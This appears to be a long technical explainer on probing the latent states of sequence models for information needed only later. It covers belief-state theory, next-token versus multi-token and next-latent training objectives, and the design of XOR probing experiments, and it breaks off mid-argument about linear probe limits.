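# Probing belief states for information that only matters later

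## What are a belief state and a probe?

A neural network that processes a sequence often receives information well before it matters. The network's outputs in the meantime do not show whether it has kept that information, so researchers freeze the network and train a small model, called a probe, to predict the information from the network's activations. The belief state, a concept from theory that predates deep learning, is the information a perfect predictor would have to keep at each step.

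The T-maze, a memory test that goes back to work by Bakker in 2001, is the standard small example of information that only matters later. In the version that *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes, an agent starts in one of two corridors with equal probability. A signal in the first cell shows which corridor it is, but the two corridors then look identical until the junction, where turning to the correct side earns 4 points and turning to the wrong side loses 0.1. The signal's one bit of information determines the correct turn but doesn't affect any earlier action, because the right action in the corridor is always to walk on. An agent that has forgotten the signal by the junction can only guess, which earns 1.95 points on average.

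Deferred information is information that doesn't help with the current output but helps with a later one. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) count it exactly in a robot task. An early cue shows the robot which of two sides to grasp an object on and which of two slots to place it in, and then the robot waits. The robot's action during the wait is the same for all four combinations, so choosing it requires zero bits of memory. But the robot must carry two bits through the wait, one bit after the grasp, and none once it has placed the object.

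### The belief state and its update

The theory starts from the source of the data, not from the network. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves among a set of states that an observer cannot see and emits a visible token at each move. For every token x there is a matrix T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, now in state i, emits x and moves to state j. An observer who knows these matrices but sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. The row vector of those probabilities, η, is the belief state. When the next token x arrives, the observer updates it by a rule that Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write as

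η' = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)·1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so that the denominator adds up the entries of ηT(x). This is Bayes' rule: the numerator weighs each state by how well it accounts for the token, and the division makes the probabilities sum to one again.

For example, a process might have two hidden states, A and B. It emits the token 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and otherwise emits 0. After each token it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. The first row of T(1) is then (0.8 × 0.9, 0.8 × 0.1) = (0.72, 0.08), and the second is (0.2 × 0.1, 0.2 × 0.9) = (0.02, 0.18). If the observer starts with no idea which state the process is in, η = (0.5, 0.5), and sees a 1, the first entry of ηT(1) is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.37, and the second is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.13. They sum to 0.5, which was the probability of seeing a 1. Dividing by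 it gives η' = (0.74, 0.26). The observer can then update this belief without going back to the earlier tokens, to about (0.84, 0.16) after a second 1 or about (0.43, 0.57) after a 0.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought this idea from operations research into artificial intelligence. Its example is a robot that navigates an office building with unreliable sensors and wheels. If the robot kept only its most probable location, it could not detect that it was lost and should stop to read a sign. The paper therefore defines the belief state as the full probability distribution over locations, which the robot updates using its last action and what it observed.

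A belief state contains more information than a prediction of the next token. One process in the paper by Shai and colleagues repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random 0 or 1. An observer who has just seen 0 then 1 knows that the random digit is next and that a 0 follows it. An observer who has just seen 1 then 0 cannot tell whether that last 0 was the random digit or the fixed one. Both should give even odds on the next token, but for the token after that, the first should give a 0 probability 1 and the second should give it probability 1/4. The belief state keeps this difference between the two pasts, which is called deferred information.

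### Sufficient and minimal summaries

A belief state can be defined without a hidden Markov model. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any function of the past that gives the same value for every expectation about the future as the full past would. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) states the same condition in terms of sampling, calling a vector a belief state if some randomised procedure can generate the rest of the sequence with the correct probabilities from that vector alone. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

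A sufficient summary must contain everything needed to predict the future, but it can contain more. Even the complete past is a belief state, though a wasteful one. For example, in a task from *The Belief State Transformer*, a network receives the full list of a graph's connections and must output one path through it. A network that stored the whole list would have all the information it needs, but it would also store connections that never affect the path.

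A minimal belief state keeps only the information needed to predict the future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, construct it by grouping pasts together exactly when they give the same probabilities for the whole future. Two pasts that give the same probabilities for the next ten tokens but different ones for the eleventh go into different groups. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that any other summary that predicts equally well can split these groups further but cannot merge them, leaving aside pasts of probability zero. The minimal belief state can therefore be computed from any sufficient one, and no sufficient one needs less memory, measured as the entropy of the summary in bits.

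This affects the choice of what to probe for. If the minimal belief state determines a variable, then every network whose latent state (the vector of internal activations it holds at one point in a sequence) is a belief state must carry that variable in some form. The theory doesn't predict whether a network carries any other variable, since its latent state can be a belief state either way. Training on next-token prediction alone does not guarantee that the latent state is a belief state.

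Whether information is surplus also depends on whether the summary is used to choose actions or to predict observations. Li and colleagues consider a variant in which the robot sees the placement slot a second time before it needs it. A memory used only to choose the right actions can drop the slot, because the second display will show it again. But a belief state that predicts everything the robot will observe must keep the slot, because it determines what that display will show. So if a researcher probes for the slot and doesn't find it, that is a defect in a network meant to predict its observations, but may not be one in a network meant to act.

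### Where a network can keep the past

Like the belief update, a recurrent network computes its new state from the old state and the new input. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) writes this as h_k = u(h_{k−1}, x_k), where the vector h has the same size at every step. "Hidden states" in the title means the network's activations, not the states of a hidden Markov model. Information from the past can affect a later output only through h, unless later inputs supply it again.

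A transformer has no such bottleneck. At every token position, each attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector and adds them to the key–value cache, which grows with every token. A later position computes a query, compares it with all the stored keys, and takes in a mixture of the values whose keys match best. Park and Yang (2026) point out in *When Less Memory Helps* that a transformer fits the recurrent equation only if the whole cache counts as its state.

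In their experiments, networks read a list of random key–value records and then had to give the value for one key. In some runs, they were also given that key before the list. With 1,024 records, a small RWKV-7 recurrent network recalled 95% of the values when it was given the key in advance and 7.5% when it wasn't. A transformer recalled every value either way. Without advance notice, the recurrent network had to allocate its limited memory before it received the key, while the transformer could look up the value afterward.

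One latent state therefore holds only part of a transformer's memory. Researchers usually examine the residual stream, the running total at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Halfway down the T-maze corridor, a transformer's residual stream might contain no trace of the signal, and the agent could still turn the right way, because an attention layer can fetch the signal from the first position when the agent reaches the junction. If a recurrent network's state contained no trace of the signal at that point, the network would have lost it permanently. Even networks that predict equally well can organize information differently. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports that transformers and recurrent networks reached the same optimal loss on a simple random-walk task, but only the transformers computed the state of the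 small world as a separate stage that a linear readout could recover.

### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent halfway down the corridor still carries the signal. She runs the trained agent through several thousand episodes, records its latent state at the fifth step of each, and labels each recorded vector with the signal from that episode's first cell. She then trains a classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the vector. The agent's weights stay fixed, so training the probe adds no information to the latent states. Finally, she measures the probe's accuracy on episodes she held out of training.

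The usual probe is linear. It computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the latent state, W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector, and the softmax function converts the result to class probabilities. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named the tool and compared it to a thermometer, which takes a reading without changing what it measures. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to two earlier studies, from 2015, that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

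Some researchers use a small multilayer network instead, which can detect patterns that no weighted sum of the activations reveals. *The Belief State Transformer* uses one to test how much of the future path a latent state contains. Belinkov notes that researchers disagree about which kind of probe to use. A more powerful probe gives a better estimate of how much information is present, but it is also more likely to compute the answer itself rather than extract it from the activations. When the target is continuous, like the probabilities in a belief state, the probe is a regression and its score is its error. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from activations to the correct belief state on 20% of their data and tested it on the other 80%.

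A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing would be right. With two equally common labels, guessing is right 50% of the time, but if 70% of the labels are "left", a probe that ignores the latent state and always answers "left" scores 70%. Sample size also matters, since 53% accuracy on 1,000 held-out episodes with balanced labels is still within two standard errors of guessing. Even a probe that beats chance may do so for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned.

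### Decodable, stored, used

Researchers cite probe results in support of three different claims. A probe directly tests only one of them, that the information is decodable, meaning that a given kind of probe can predict it from the latent state on new data. Decodability therefore depends on both the latent state and the probe. In Alain and Bengio's measurements on ResNet-50, an image classifier, a linear probe on the raw pixels got the class wrong 99% of the time, against 31% for a probe on the last block of layers. No layer can add information about an image that the pixels lacked, so the network helped the probe almost entirely by rearranging information that was already there. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accordingly treats decodability as a matter of degree, which depends on how complex the decoder may be and how much data it gets.

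The claim that the network stored the information is about the network alone. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines the nearest formal notion, encoding, as mutual information between the latent state and the variable, without reference to a probe. It proves that a state can encode a variable that no probe can predict to a required accuracy. For example, suppose the only relevant content of a state is a bit that agrees with the label 60% of the time. The state holds about 0.03 bits of information about the label, but no probe can bring the error below 40%.

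Mutual information alone doesn't show that an agent stored a signal over time, because the information may have reached the latent state by some route other than memory. If the signal stayed visible all along the corridor, a probe would succeed on an agent with no memory. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that a deterministic network's activations contain no information that wasn't already in its input, and recommends comparing a probe with a baseline that reconstructs the variable directly from the input. Li and colleagues warn of a subtler route in physical agents, where a robot can encode the cue in its own pose, for instance by leaning towards the correct side while it waits, and then recover the cue from its sensors. They also show that a readout can miss information that is stored. In the task that requires two bits, a compressed readout of a recurrent network's state registered only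 1.06 bits, because the rest was in a part of the state that the readout did not cover.

Probe accuracy, however high, cannot show that the network uses the information to produce its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a parallel from neuroscience. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it. The usual test is an intervention, a deliberate change to the latent state. In the T-maze, a researcher could wait until an agent is halfway down the corridor, then overwrite the part of its latent state that the probe relies on with the pattern for the other signal. If the agent then turns the other way at the junction, its choice depends on that part of the state. Another agent might give the same probe accuracy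 but still turn the way it would have without the change.

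## Does training require a network to keep information it does not need yet?

Most sequence models learn by next-token prediction. At each position the network outputs probabilities for the next token, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. *The Belief State Transformer* proves, with examples small enough to check by hand, that even a network that does this perfectly may have latent states that lack information needed only later. Some other objectives do require the network to keep that information, at least if it optimises them perfectly.

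### A perfect predictor that forgets

The proofs treat a network as an encoder F, which turns the tokens so far into a latent state, and an output head, which uses only that state to compute probabilities for the next token. According to Theorem 3 of the paper, for some sources of data, a next-token predictor can be perfect even though its latent state at the output head is not a belief state.

The source in the proof emits ACA or BCB with equal probability. The encoder outputs a pair of numbers:

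- (−1, −1) before any token
- (−1, 1) after A, and also after B
- (1, −1) after AC
- (1, 1) after BC

The output head gives even odds on A and B for the first of these vectors, and predicts C, A and B with certainty for the others, in that order. The usual measure of error is log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. This network's loss is 1 bit on the first token, which is a fair coin flip, and 0 on the other two, so no predictor can do better. Yet its state is the same after A as after B. Anyone given only that state, (−1, 1), would have to guess the third token, and a probe for the first token would score 50%.

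The network still gets the third token right because its encoder rereads the whole prefix at every position. In a transformer, attention at the second position would fetch the first token, which requires the keys or values at the first position to differ between A and B. The network computes those from the residual stream there, so some earlier layer at the first position must still distinguish A from B, even though the final vector doesn't. If the delay were longer, as in ACCCA and BCCCB, the network would need the first token only at the fourth position, so the second and third positions might contain no trace of it at any layer.

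This helps reconcile Theorem 3 with a claim that seems to contradict it. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), Shai and colleagues showed that transformers minimising next-token loss must represent the probabilities of the entire future. That can be true of the network as a whole, across all its layers and positions, without being true of the single vector that reaches the output head. A researcher who probes only that vector for these probabilities is testing for information that the next-token objective doesn't require it to hold.

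Theorem 3 shows that a forgetful predictor can exist, but not that training will produce one. An encoder that gave A and B different states would have exactly the same loss, so the objective favors neither encoder. Real training isn't quite so neutral, because each position of a transformer also supplies keys and values to later positions. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) points out that later prediction errors therefore shape the earlier position too.

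### Predicting later tokens separately

An obvious remedy is to make the network predict further ahead. Many large language models already train this way, including DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, as Teoh (2026) notes in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*. In the simplest version of multi-token prediction, several output heads read the same latent state, and each predicts the token at a different distance. This works for ACA and BCB because one head has to predict the third token from the state after the first. If A and B shared a state, that head's loss would be 1 bit higher.

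Theorem 4 shows that the remedy doesn't always work. Its source emits DAA, DBB, SAB or SBA with equal probability, so the last two letters match after D and differ after S. The table compares an encoder that is optimal for multi-token prediction with the minimal belief state.

| Tokens so far | Possible continuations | Latent state in the counterexample | What a minimal belief state keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
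| D | AA or BB | (−1, 1) | D |
| S | AB or BA | (−1, 1) | S |
| DA | A | (1, −1) | "A is next" |
| SB | A | (1, −1) | "A is next" |
| DB | B | (1, 1) | "B is next" |
| SA | B | (1, 1) | "B is next" |

The encoder gives D and S the same state, and this costs the separate heads nothing. Whichever of the two came first, the second token is A or B with equal probability, and so is the third. The first token matters only for how they combine. Without it, the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. With it, only two pairs remain, which is 1 bit. Writing X₁, X₂ and X₃ for the tokens, I for mutual information and H for entropy:

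I(X₁; X₂) = 0

I(X₁; X₃) = 0

I(X₁; X₂, X₃) = H(X₂, X₃) − H(X₂, X₃ | X₁) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit

After the first token, two separate heads have a combined loss of 2 bits, 1 bit each, whether or not the state records if that token was D or S. A single head that predicts the pair jointly would have a loss of 1 bit if the state recorded the first token and 2 bits if it didn't. Training therefore favors keeping the first token only when the network predicts the pair jointly.

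The gap can be larger than one bit. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (Ahn, Lamb and Langford, 2025) describes a sequence that starts with four random bits. The next three bits repeat the first three if the fourth is 1 and invert them if it is 0. Just after the third bit, each of the next four bits, taken alone, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the first three bits carry 3 bits of information about those four together, and separate heads would let the network drop all of it.

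### What is left after the second input

In the D and S sequences, the third token is the XOR of the first two, with D and A counted as 0 and S and B as 1. It is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. After two tokens, the future depends only on this XOR, so the belief state no longer needs to record the individual tokens. A minimal representation therefore has one state for DA and SB and another for DB and SA.

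That single bit contains no information about either input alone. In the state where A is next, the first token was equally likely to be D or S, and the second was equally likely to be A or B. If a network had minimal belief states and predicted perfectly, a probe for either token at this point would score 50%, while a probe for their XOR could score 100%.

A belief state therefore has to keep the first token for only one step. After the first token, it must distinguish D from S. After the second, it only has to keep the relation, and after the third it doesn't have to keep anything, because the sequence ends. If a network's belief state isn't minimal and stores both inputs separately, a probe could find all three variables.

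### Objectives that do require a belief state

Ahn and colleagues train a single latent state to predict the next several tokens jointly. To predict the third token, a small extra module combines the state after the first token with the actual second token. The module must output A when given the state after D and the token A, but B when given the state after S and the same token. The network can't do both if D and S lead to the same state.

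The module must have no other access to the past. DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction also supplies the actual tokens in between, but its extra layers attend to the whole history. Ahn and colleagues argue that those layers can get the information they need from that history, so the latent state doesn't have to contain it.

Joint prediction also covers only a limited number of future tokens. Teoh and colleagues prove that it yields belief states if the process is k-observable and the network predicts the next k tokens jointly. A process is k-observable if any two pasts that give the same probabilities for the next k tokens also give the same probabilities for everything after them. The D and S sequences are k-observable with k = 2. But if a signal first affects the sequence 100 tokens later, two pasts with different signals may give identical probabilities for the next 99 tokens.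 In that case, an objective that covers only those 99 tokens does not reward the network for keeping the signal.

The Belief State Transformer has no such horizon. Its forward encoder F reads a prefix of the sequence, and its backward encoder B reads a suffix. The model is trained to use the two resulting vectors to predict the token just after the prefix and the token just before the suffix, for prefixes and suffixes of all lengths, including empty ones. By Theorem 2, if both predictions are perfect for every prefix and suffix, then F(prefix) is a belief state.

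The proof generates the rest of the sequence backwards. By the chain rule of probability, for a prefix of length t and a full sequence of length T,

P(x_{t+1}, …, x_T | prefix) = P(x_T | prefix) × P(x_{T−1} | prefix, x_T) × … × P(x_{t+1} | prefix, x_{t+2}, …, x_T)

Every factor on the right is the probability of a token given the prefix and everything after that token, which is what the previous-token head outputs. So one can start with an empty suffix, draw the last token, feed it to the backward encoder, draw the token before it, and continue until the suffix reaches the prefix. The backward encoder never receives the prefix, so all the information about the prefix comes from F(prefix). That vector is therefore enough to generate the future with the correct probabilities, which is the definition of a belief state.

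In the example, suppose the prefix is D and the procedure draws A as the last token. The head must identify the preceding token as A too. If the prefix had been S, the correct answer would have been B, so an encoder that merged D and S would fail.

*Prediction of the next latent state.* Next-Latent Prediction, by Teoh and colleagues, keeps an ordinary transformer and adds a small network, the latent dynamics model, during training. This model receives the current latent state and the next token, and must predict the transformer's next latent state. In symbols, for a deterministic transformer with final-layer state h_t, the two requirements are:

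- the output head computes the correct probabilities for x_{t+1} from h_t
- some function f satisfies h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1})

Their theorem states that if both requirements hold at every step, every h_t is a belief state. The proof works backwards from the end. The state before the last token only has to predict that token, which the first requirement ensures. Suppose that h_{k+1} is a belief state. From h_k, the output head gives the right probabilities for the next token, and for each possible token, f gives the state h_{k+1}, which is enough to predict the rest of the sequence. So h_k is also a belief state, and the same argument applies at each earlier step.

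For the sequences ACA and BCB, the states after AC and BC must differ because different tokens follow them. The dynamics model has to compute those two states from the states after A and B and the same token C, so the states after A and B must differ too. The need to predict the third token therefore constrains the state after the first, even though the dynamics model predicts only one step ahead.

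As with joint prediction, the guarantee depends on a bottleneck. Teoh and colleagues use a three-layer network without attention as the dynamics model, and they warn that a model with access to all earlier latent states could look up the past instead. They also treat the target h_{t+1} as fixed when they compute the gradient, to prevent the states from collapsing into something trivial to predict. As a result, the loss changes the earlier state to make it more informative about the later one.

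Neither theorem guarantees a *minimal* belief state. A transformer whose latent state recorded the entire past would satisfy both requirements of Next-Latent Prediction, since appending a token to a record is a valid function f.

### What ideal optimisation leaves open

Both theorems assume that the network's predictions exactly match the true probabilities for every past that can occur, whereas a real network only reaches a low average loss. Meeting this assumption requires a network large enough to represent the solution, enough data to identify it, and a training procedure that finds it.

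A network can reach a low average loss even if it forgets information it will need later. Suppose that the first token affects the ending of only one sequence in a thousand, and that without it the network would have to guess between two equally likely endings. Forgetting the first token would then raise the average loss by 0.001 bits per sequence. A network with the lowest possible loss must remember the token, but training might never eliminate such a small error.

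Extra training objectives for the latent state can also compete with next-token prediction. Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and compared their perplexity, a measure of next-token error (lower is better). The model trained only on next-token prediction scored 10.52, compared with 10.83 when one step of Next-Latent Prediction was added and 11.08 with joint prediction of one additional token. The objectives don't conflict for an ideal network, since a belief state contains everything that the next token depends on, but the added objectives seem to have made these finite networks worse at predicting the next token.

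Their experiment on taxi routes in Manhattan illustrates how far real networks remain from the ideal. They trained transformers on random drives written as sequences of turns, and with every training objective the model's top prediction was always a legal turn. The researchers then gave each model two different routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination. A model with a correct belief about its position should continue both in the same way. The transformer trained only on next-token prediction did so in 65% of cases, the one with Next-Latent Prediction in 71%, and the one with joint prediction in just 32%. Next-Latent Prediction did better than next-token training, as the theory would suggest, but it still continued equivalent routes differently in 29% of cases.

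Optimisation can also fail outright. In the star-graph task, several arms lead out from a start node, and the network must output the path to a given goal. *The Belief State Transformer* observes that next-token training soon finds the shortcut of choosing any arm and following its edges. The network then predicts every step correctly except the first, which it guesses, so its success rate is one divided by the number of arms. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that once the network has learned this shortcut, learning the correct first step is at least as hard as learning parity, the XOR of a whole string of bits.

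The proof turns a bit string into a graph with two arms. Each bit determines whether the arms cross at the corresponding point, so the correct first step depends on whether the number of crossings is even or odd (its parity). Gradient-based training is known to be bad at learning parity, because knowing only some of the bits gives no information about the answer. A transformer can represent the solution to the star graph, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

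The Belief State Transformer solved all three types of star graph in that paper, with two or five arms. Without its previous-token head, or without its backward encoder, it did no better than guessing. Teoh and colleagues then made the task harder by using a fixed set of 200,000 training examples and twice as many node labels. On this version, the Belief State Transformer began to fail on graphs with seven arms, while Next-Latent Prediction stayed close to 100%. In theory, both objectives lead to belief states, so the difference must arise because the experiment did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

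In the large language models, Next-Latent Prediction's error in predicting latent states rose near the end of training, as the learning rate fell. The researchers tried several fixes, but none worked. The tokens that the dynamics model proposed several steps ahead kept improving over the same period, so the rise may reflect a change in the scale or geometry of the latent states rather than a loss of information.

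### Why recurrent networks are under more pressure

A recurrent network computes its next full state from its current one and the next token, so it meets one of the two requirements of Next-Latent Prediction by construction. The proof above therefore applies with h_t as the network's full state and the network's own update rule in place of the dynamics model. If a recurrent network predicts the next token perfectly at every step, its full state must be a belief state.

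In the counterexamples, a recurrent network that had the same state after A and after B would also have the same state after AC and after BC, so it would have to guess the third token, with a loss of 1 bit. Merging D and S would have the same effect. A transformer avoids this loss because it can look back at earlier tokens. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives this lack of pressure to compress as the reason for adding Next-Latent Prediction to a transformer.

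The result concerns the full state, which can be larger than the vector that the output head receives. In an LSTM, a common recurrent design, a gate controls how much of a separate memory cell's content enters the output vector. While the gate is closed, the cell can store the first token without passing it to the output vector. A researcher who probes only the output vector could then wrongly conclude that the network no longer stores the token.

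A recurrent network may still fail to keep the information, since the argument again assumes perfect prediction. It may lack the capacity, which was the limit for the recurrent network in Park and Yang's recall task. Training may also never teach it to store the information. The error from forgetting appears only when the network needs the information, perhaps hundreds of steps after it should have stored it. The standard training method, backpropagation through time, carries the error signal back through every update in between. If each update shrinks the signal by 10%, only about 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps. If each update enlarges the signal instead, it becomes unstable. To save computation, practitioners often stop the backward pass after a fixed number of steps, which removes the direct signal for anything stored earlier.

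In *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence*, Kumar and Isola (2026) tested how much this matters. Recurrent networks trained with backpropagation through time did poorly on longer sequences even when the task was only to retrieve one earlier item. The networks also did poorly at generating handwritten digits pixel by pixel, row by row, where the continuation of a pen stroke can depend on pixels from hundreds of steps before. Recurrent networks with the same basic design did much better on both tasks with a different training method, so the memory was not the main problem. In that method, a transformer first learned to compress the past into a memory that predicts the future, and the recurrent network then learned to reproduce that memory one update at a time.

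In a comparison directly relevant to the next-latent idea, Kumar and Isola used the retrieval task and shortened the stretch of future that the memory had to predict until it no longer reached the answer. Training failed if the recurrent network learned from the transformer's memories without influencing them. It succeeded if the transformer also had to make each memory predictable from the one before it, even when the stretch was only one step long. They infer that the need for the item spread backwards by about one position per training update, so a delay of T steps would take at least T updates to learn.

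Mamba, a modern recurrent architecture, must pass everything through a state of fixed size, yet researchers had already found that it fails on star graphs under ordinary training. When Teoh and colleagues added Next-Latent Prediction, its success rate on graphs with five arms rose significantly. Mamba's updates already make its full recurrent state a function of the previous state and the next token. Next-Latent Prediction trains the final-layer vector alone to have this property, which could otherwise lack information that the full state holds.

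## How do you build a test for a relation between earlier and later inputs?

A relation variable, such as whether two inputs match, has no value until the later input arrives. After that, a network with a minimal belief state needs neither input. A test therefore has to probe for the inputs and the relation separately at every step. It must also use a task where the researcher can work out in advance what each probe could score.

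### A worked task

Suppose each sequence has 20 tokens: a bit a, eight filler letters, a bit b, eight more filler letters, a question mark, and the answer, which is a XOR b. Both bits are fair coin flips, and each filler letter is drawn at random from a set of 16. A researcher trains a network to predict the next token and confirms that it answers correctly on new sequences, because low probe scores would be expected from a network that answers at chance. She then freezes the network, records its latent state at every token, and trains separate probes for a, b and a XOR b at each position.

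The table shows the best accuracy that a belief state allows at each step. Where it shows a range, the minimal belief state allows only 50%, and one that stores more than necessary allows up to 100%.

| Latest token | a | b | a XOR b | What the network may have discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100% | 50% | 50% | Nothing |
| First filler | 100% | 50% | 50% | The filler |
| b | 50–100% | 50–100% | 100% | Everything but the XOR |
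| Second filler | 50–100% | 50–100% | 100% | Everything but the XOR |
| Question mark | 50–100% | 50–100% | 100% | Everything but the XOR |
| Answer | 50–100% | 50–100% | 50–100% | Everything |

Before b arrives, no network can beat 50% on b or on a XOR b, because the input so far contains no information about either. A higher score at those steps means the test has a fault, such as labels that are off by one position.

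With a minimal belief state, accuracy for *a* falls from 100% to 50% at the tenth token, while accuracy for the XOR rises from 50% to 100%. If accuracy for *a* stays high, the network has kept more than the relation. Recurrent networks can keep much of their input. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes linear probes that recover each of six numbers from the final state of a recurrent encoder. The probes were nearly perfect on simple recurrent networks but less accurate at some positions on GRUs and LSTMs, which have gates.

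A recurrent network that predicts perfectly has to reach these ceilings, but a transformer doesn't have to. Probes could score 50% on all three variables throughout the second filler, and the transformer could still answer correctly by retrieving both bits when it reaches the question mark.

The ceilings also depend on what the task requires. If some sequences ended with a different symbol that required only the value of a as the answer, every belief state would have to keep both bits until that symbol arrived, and there would be no crossover.

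### Balance and held-out data

Neither bit alone should help predict the XOR. If b were 1 in 70% of the sequences, a probe that could read only a would score 70% by always guessing the opposite of a, even before b arrived. With fair, independent bits, the four combinations are equally common, so neither bit alone predicts the XOR better than chance. The filler must also be independent of the label, and the researcher should ignore the final position, where the current token is the answer.

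Testing for a match takes more care when there are many possible values. Suppose a and b are each one of ten symbols and the label is whether they match. Independent draws would match only 10% of the time, so a probe that always answered "no" would score 90%. A better procedure draws a at random, copies it to b half the time, and otherwise picks b from the other nine symbols. Half of the pairs then match for every value of a and every value of b. However, this makes b easier to predict from a. Before b arrives, guessing that it will equal a is right half the time, so the baseline for predicting b rises from 10% to 50%.

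Natural text contains subtler clues. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tested whether probes could detect if a subject and a verb agree in number. The two nearly always agree in correct English, so a mismatched pair has to combine words from two sentences. If the matching pairs had come from single sentences, a probe could have succeeded by detecting whether the two words shared a context. Lee and Kondor therefore took the subject and the verb from different sentences for both matching and mismatched pairs.

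The researcher should hold out whole sequences rather than individual latent states. The states at the twelfth and thirteenth tokens of a sequence have the same bits and almost the same filler. Eight filler positions with sixteen possible letters each give over four billion strings, so the filler practically identifies the sequence. If one of those states were in the training data and the other in the test data, a probe could recognise the sequence and recall its label.

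When the items have many values, a flexible probe could also memorise which pairs match, so the test should use pairs that are not in the probe's training data. It is better to leave some symbols out of that data entirely and test on pairs made from them than to hold out a single pair such as cat–cat. If only cat–cat were held out, every remaining pair with "cat" in it would be a mismatch, and the probe would learn to predict a mismatch whenever "cat" appears. The network itself has been trained on the held-out symbols. If it represents "match" in the same way for all symbols, a linear probe will also work on the held-out ones.

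Small differences in accuracy may be noise. The standard error of an accuracy p on n independent test sequences is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.6 percentage points for p = 0.5 and n = 1,000. About one in 44 useless probes will score more than two standard errors above 50% by chance. A network with eight layers has 152 combinations of layer and position before the answer, so even if none of them held the variable, three or four probes would on average score above 53.2%. With 10,000 test sequences, the standard error drops to 0.5 points. It doesn't include variation between networks that start from different random weights, so repeating the whole procedure on several networks is worthwhile.

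### Why single future tokens are not enough

Before b arrives, probing for the future tokens themselves would reveal nothing about a, because b and the answer are each a coin flip whether or not the latent state contains a. Similarly, in the strings DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA from *The Belief State Transformer*, the second and third letters are each equally likely to be A or B whatever the first letter is, so separate prediction heads could ignore the first letter.

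A probe that predicts b and the answer together detects the loss of a, since it can get both right 50% of the time with a and only 25% without it. The probe must also predict far enough ahead. For joint prediction, Teoh and colleagues require that the next k tokens distinguish all possible futures. Here that means k = 19, because a affects nothing before the answer.

A researcher can certify a belief state only if the probe's joint loss equals that of an ideal predictor with access to the full past. She can calculate the ideal predictor's loss because she wrote the program that generates the sequences, but nobody can calculate it for natural text.

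### Which layer and which position

In a transformer, the researcher also has to choose a layer. Each attention layer reads the output of the layer below it, at its own position and at earlier ones. For example, when layer 5 at the question mark attends to b's position, it uses keys and values computed from layer 4's output there. Only the output head reads the last layer's output, which it uses to predict the next token. Later positions therefore can't read information that exists only in the last layer's output, except through the predicted token when the model generates text and receives its own output as input.

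If a XOR b is decodable at b's position only after the last layer, no layer remains to carry it to the question mark. If it is decodable after layer 3 but gone by the last layer, layer 4 can still carry it to the question mark. In a two-layer transformer, layer 1 can bring a to b's position and compute the XOR, and layer 2 can carry the result to the question mark. A one-layer transformer would compute the XOR at b's position too late for any other position to use, so it has to bring both bits to the question mark and combine them there.

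The position of b is a poor place to test memory for b, because the residual stream there starts with b's embedding. Probes for b become informative one token later.

Researchers can check their method by probing the last layer at the question mark. Lee and Kondor describe how a language model computes its output scores from its final hidden state by an affine map (weighted sums plus constants). The score for the token 1 minus the score for the token 0 is therefore a linear probe for a XOR b, and it is always right if the network always answers correctly. If a researcher's own linear probe does badly there, she probably has a mistake in her data or too few training sequences.

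*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes transformers that compute an XOR just in time. They learned Rule 150, in which the new value of each cell in a row is the XOR of three neighbouring cells. Predictions read directly from the residual stream were never correct after the first layer and always correct after the second. In one network, a neuron in the second layer had an average activation of 1.00 when the XOR was 1 and 0.00 when it was 0. The network needed that XOR for its immediate output, so a probe that found it would not have found deferred information.

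### One relation or two inputs?

Suppose all three probes score 100% during the second filler. The network may have stored the relation, or it may have stored the two bits and left the XOR for the probe to compute. A linear probe seems to settle the matter, because it can't compute an XOR from two separate bits. Say that the latent state shifts by one fixed vector when a is 1 and by another when b is 1. The probe's score then has the form s(a, b) = c + pa + qb for some numbers c, p and q, and so

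s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = s(0, 1) + s(1, 0)

because both sides equal 2c + p + q. To get all four cases right, the probe would need negative scores on the left and positive scores on the right, which is impossible. It can get three right. The score a + b − 0.5, for example, is wrong only when both bits are 1. The ceiling is therefore 75%.

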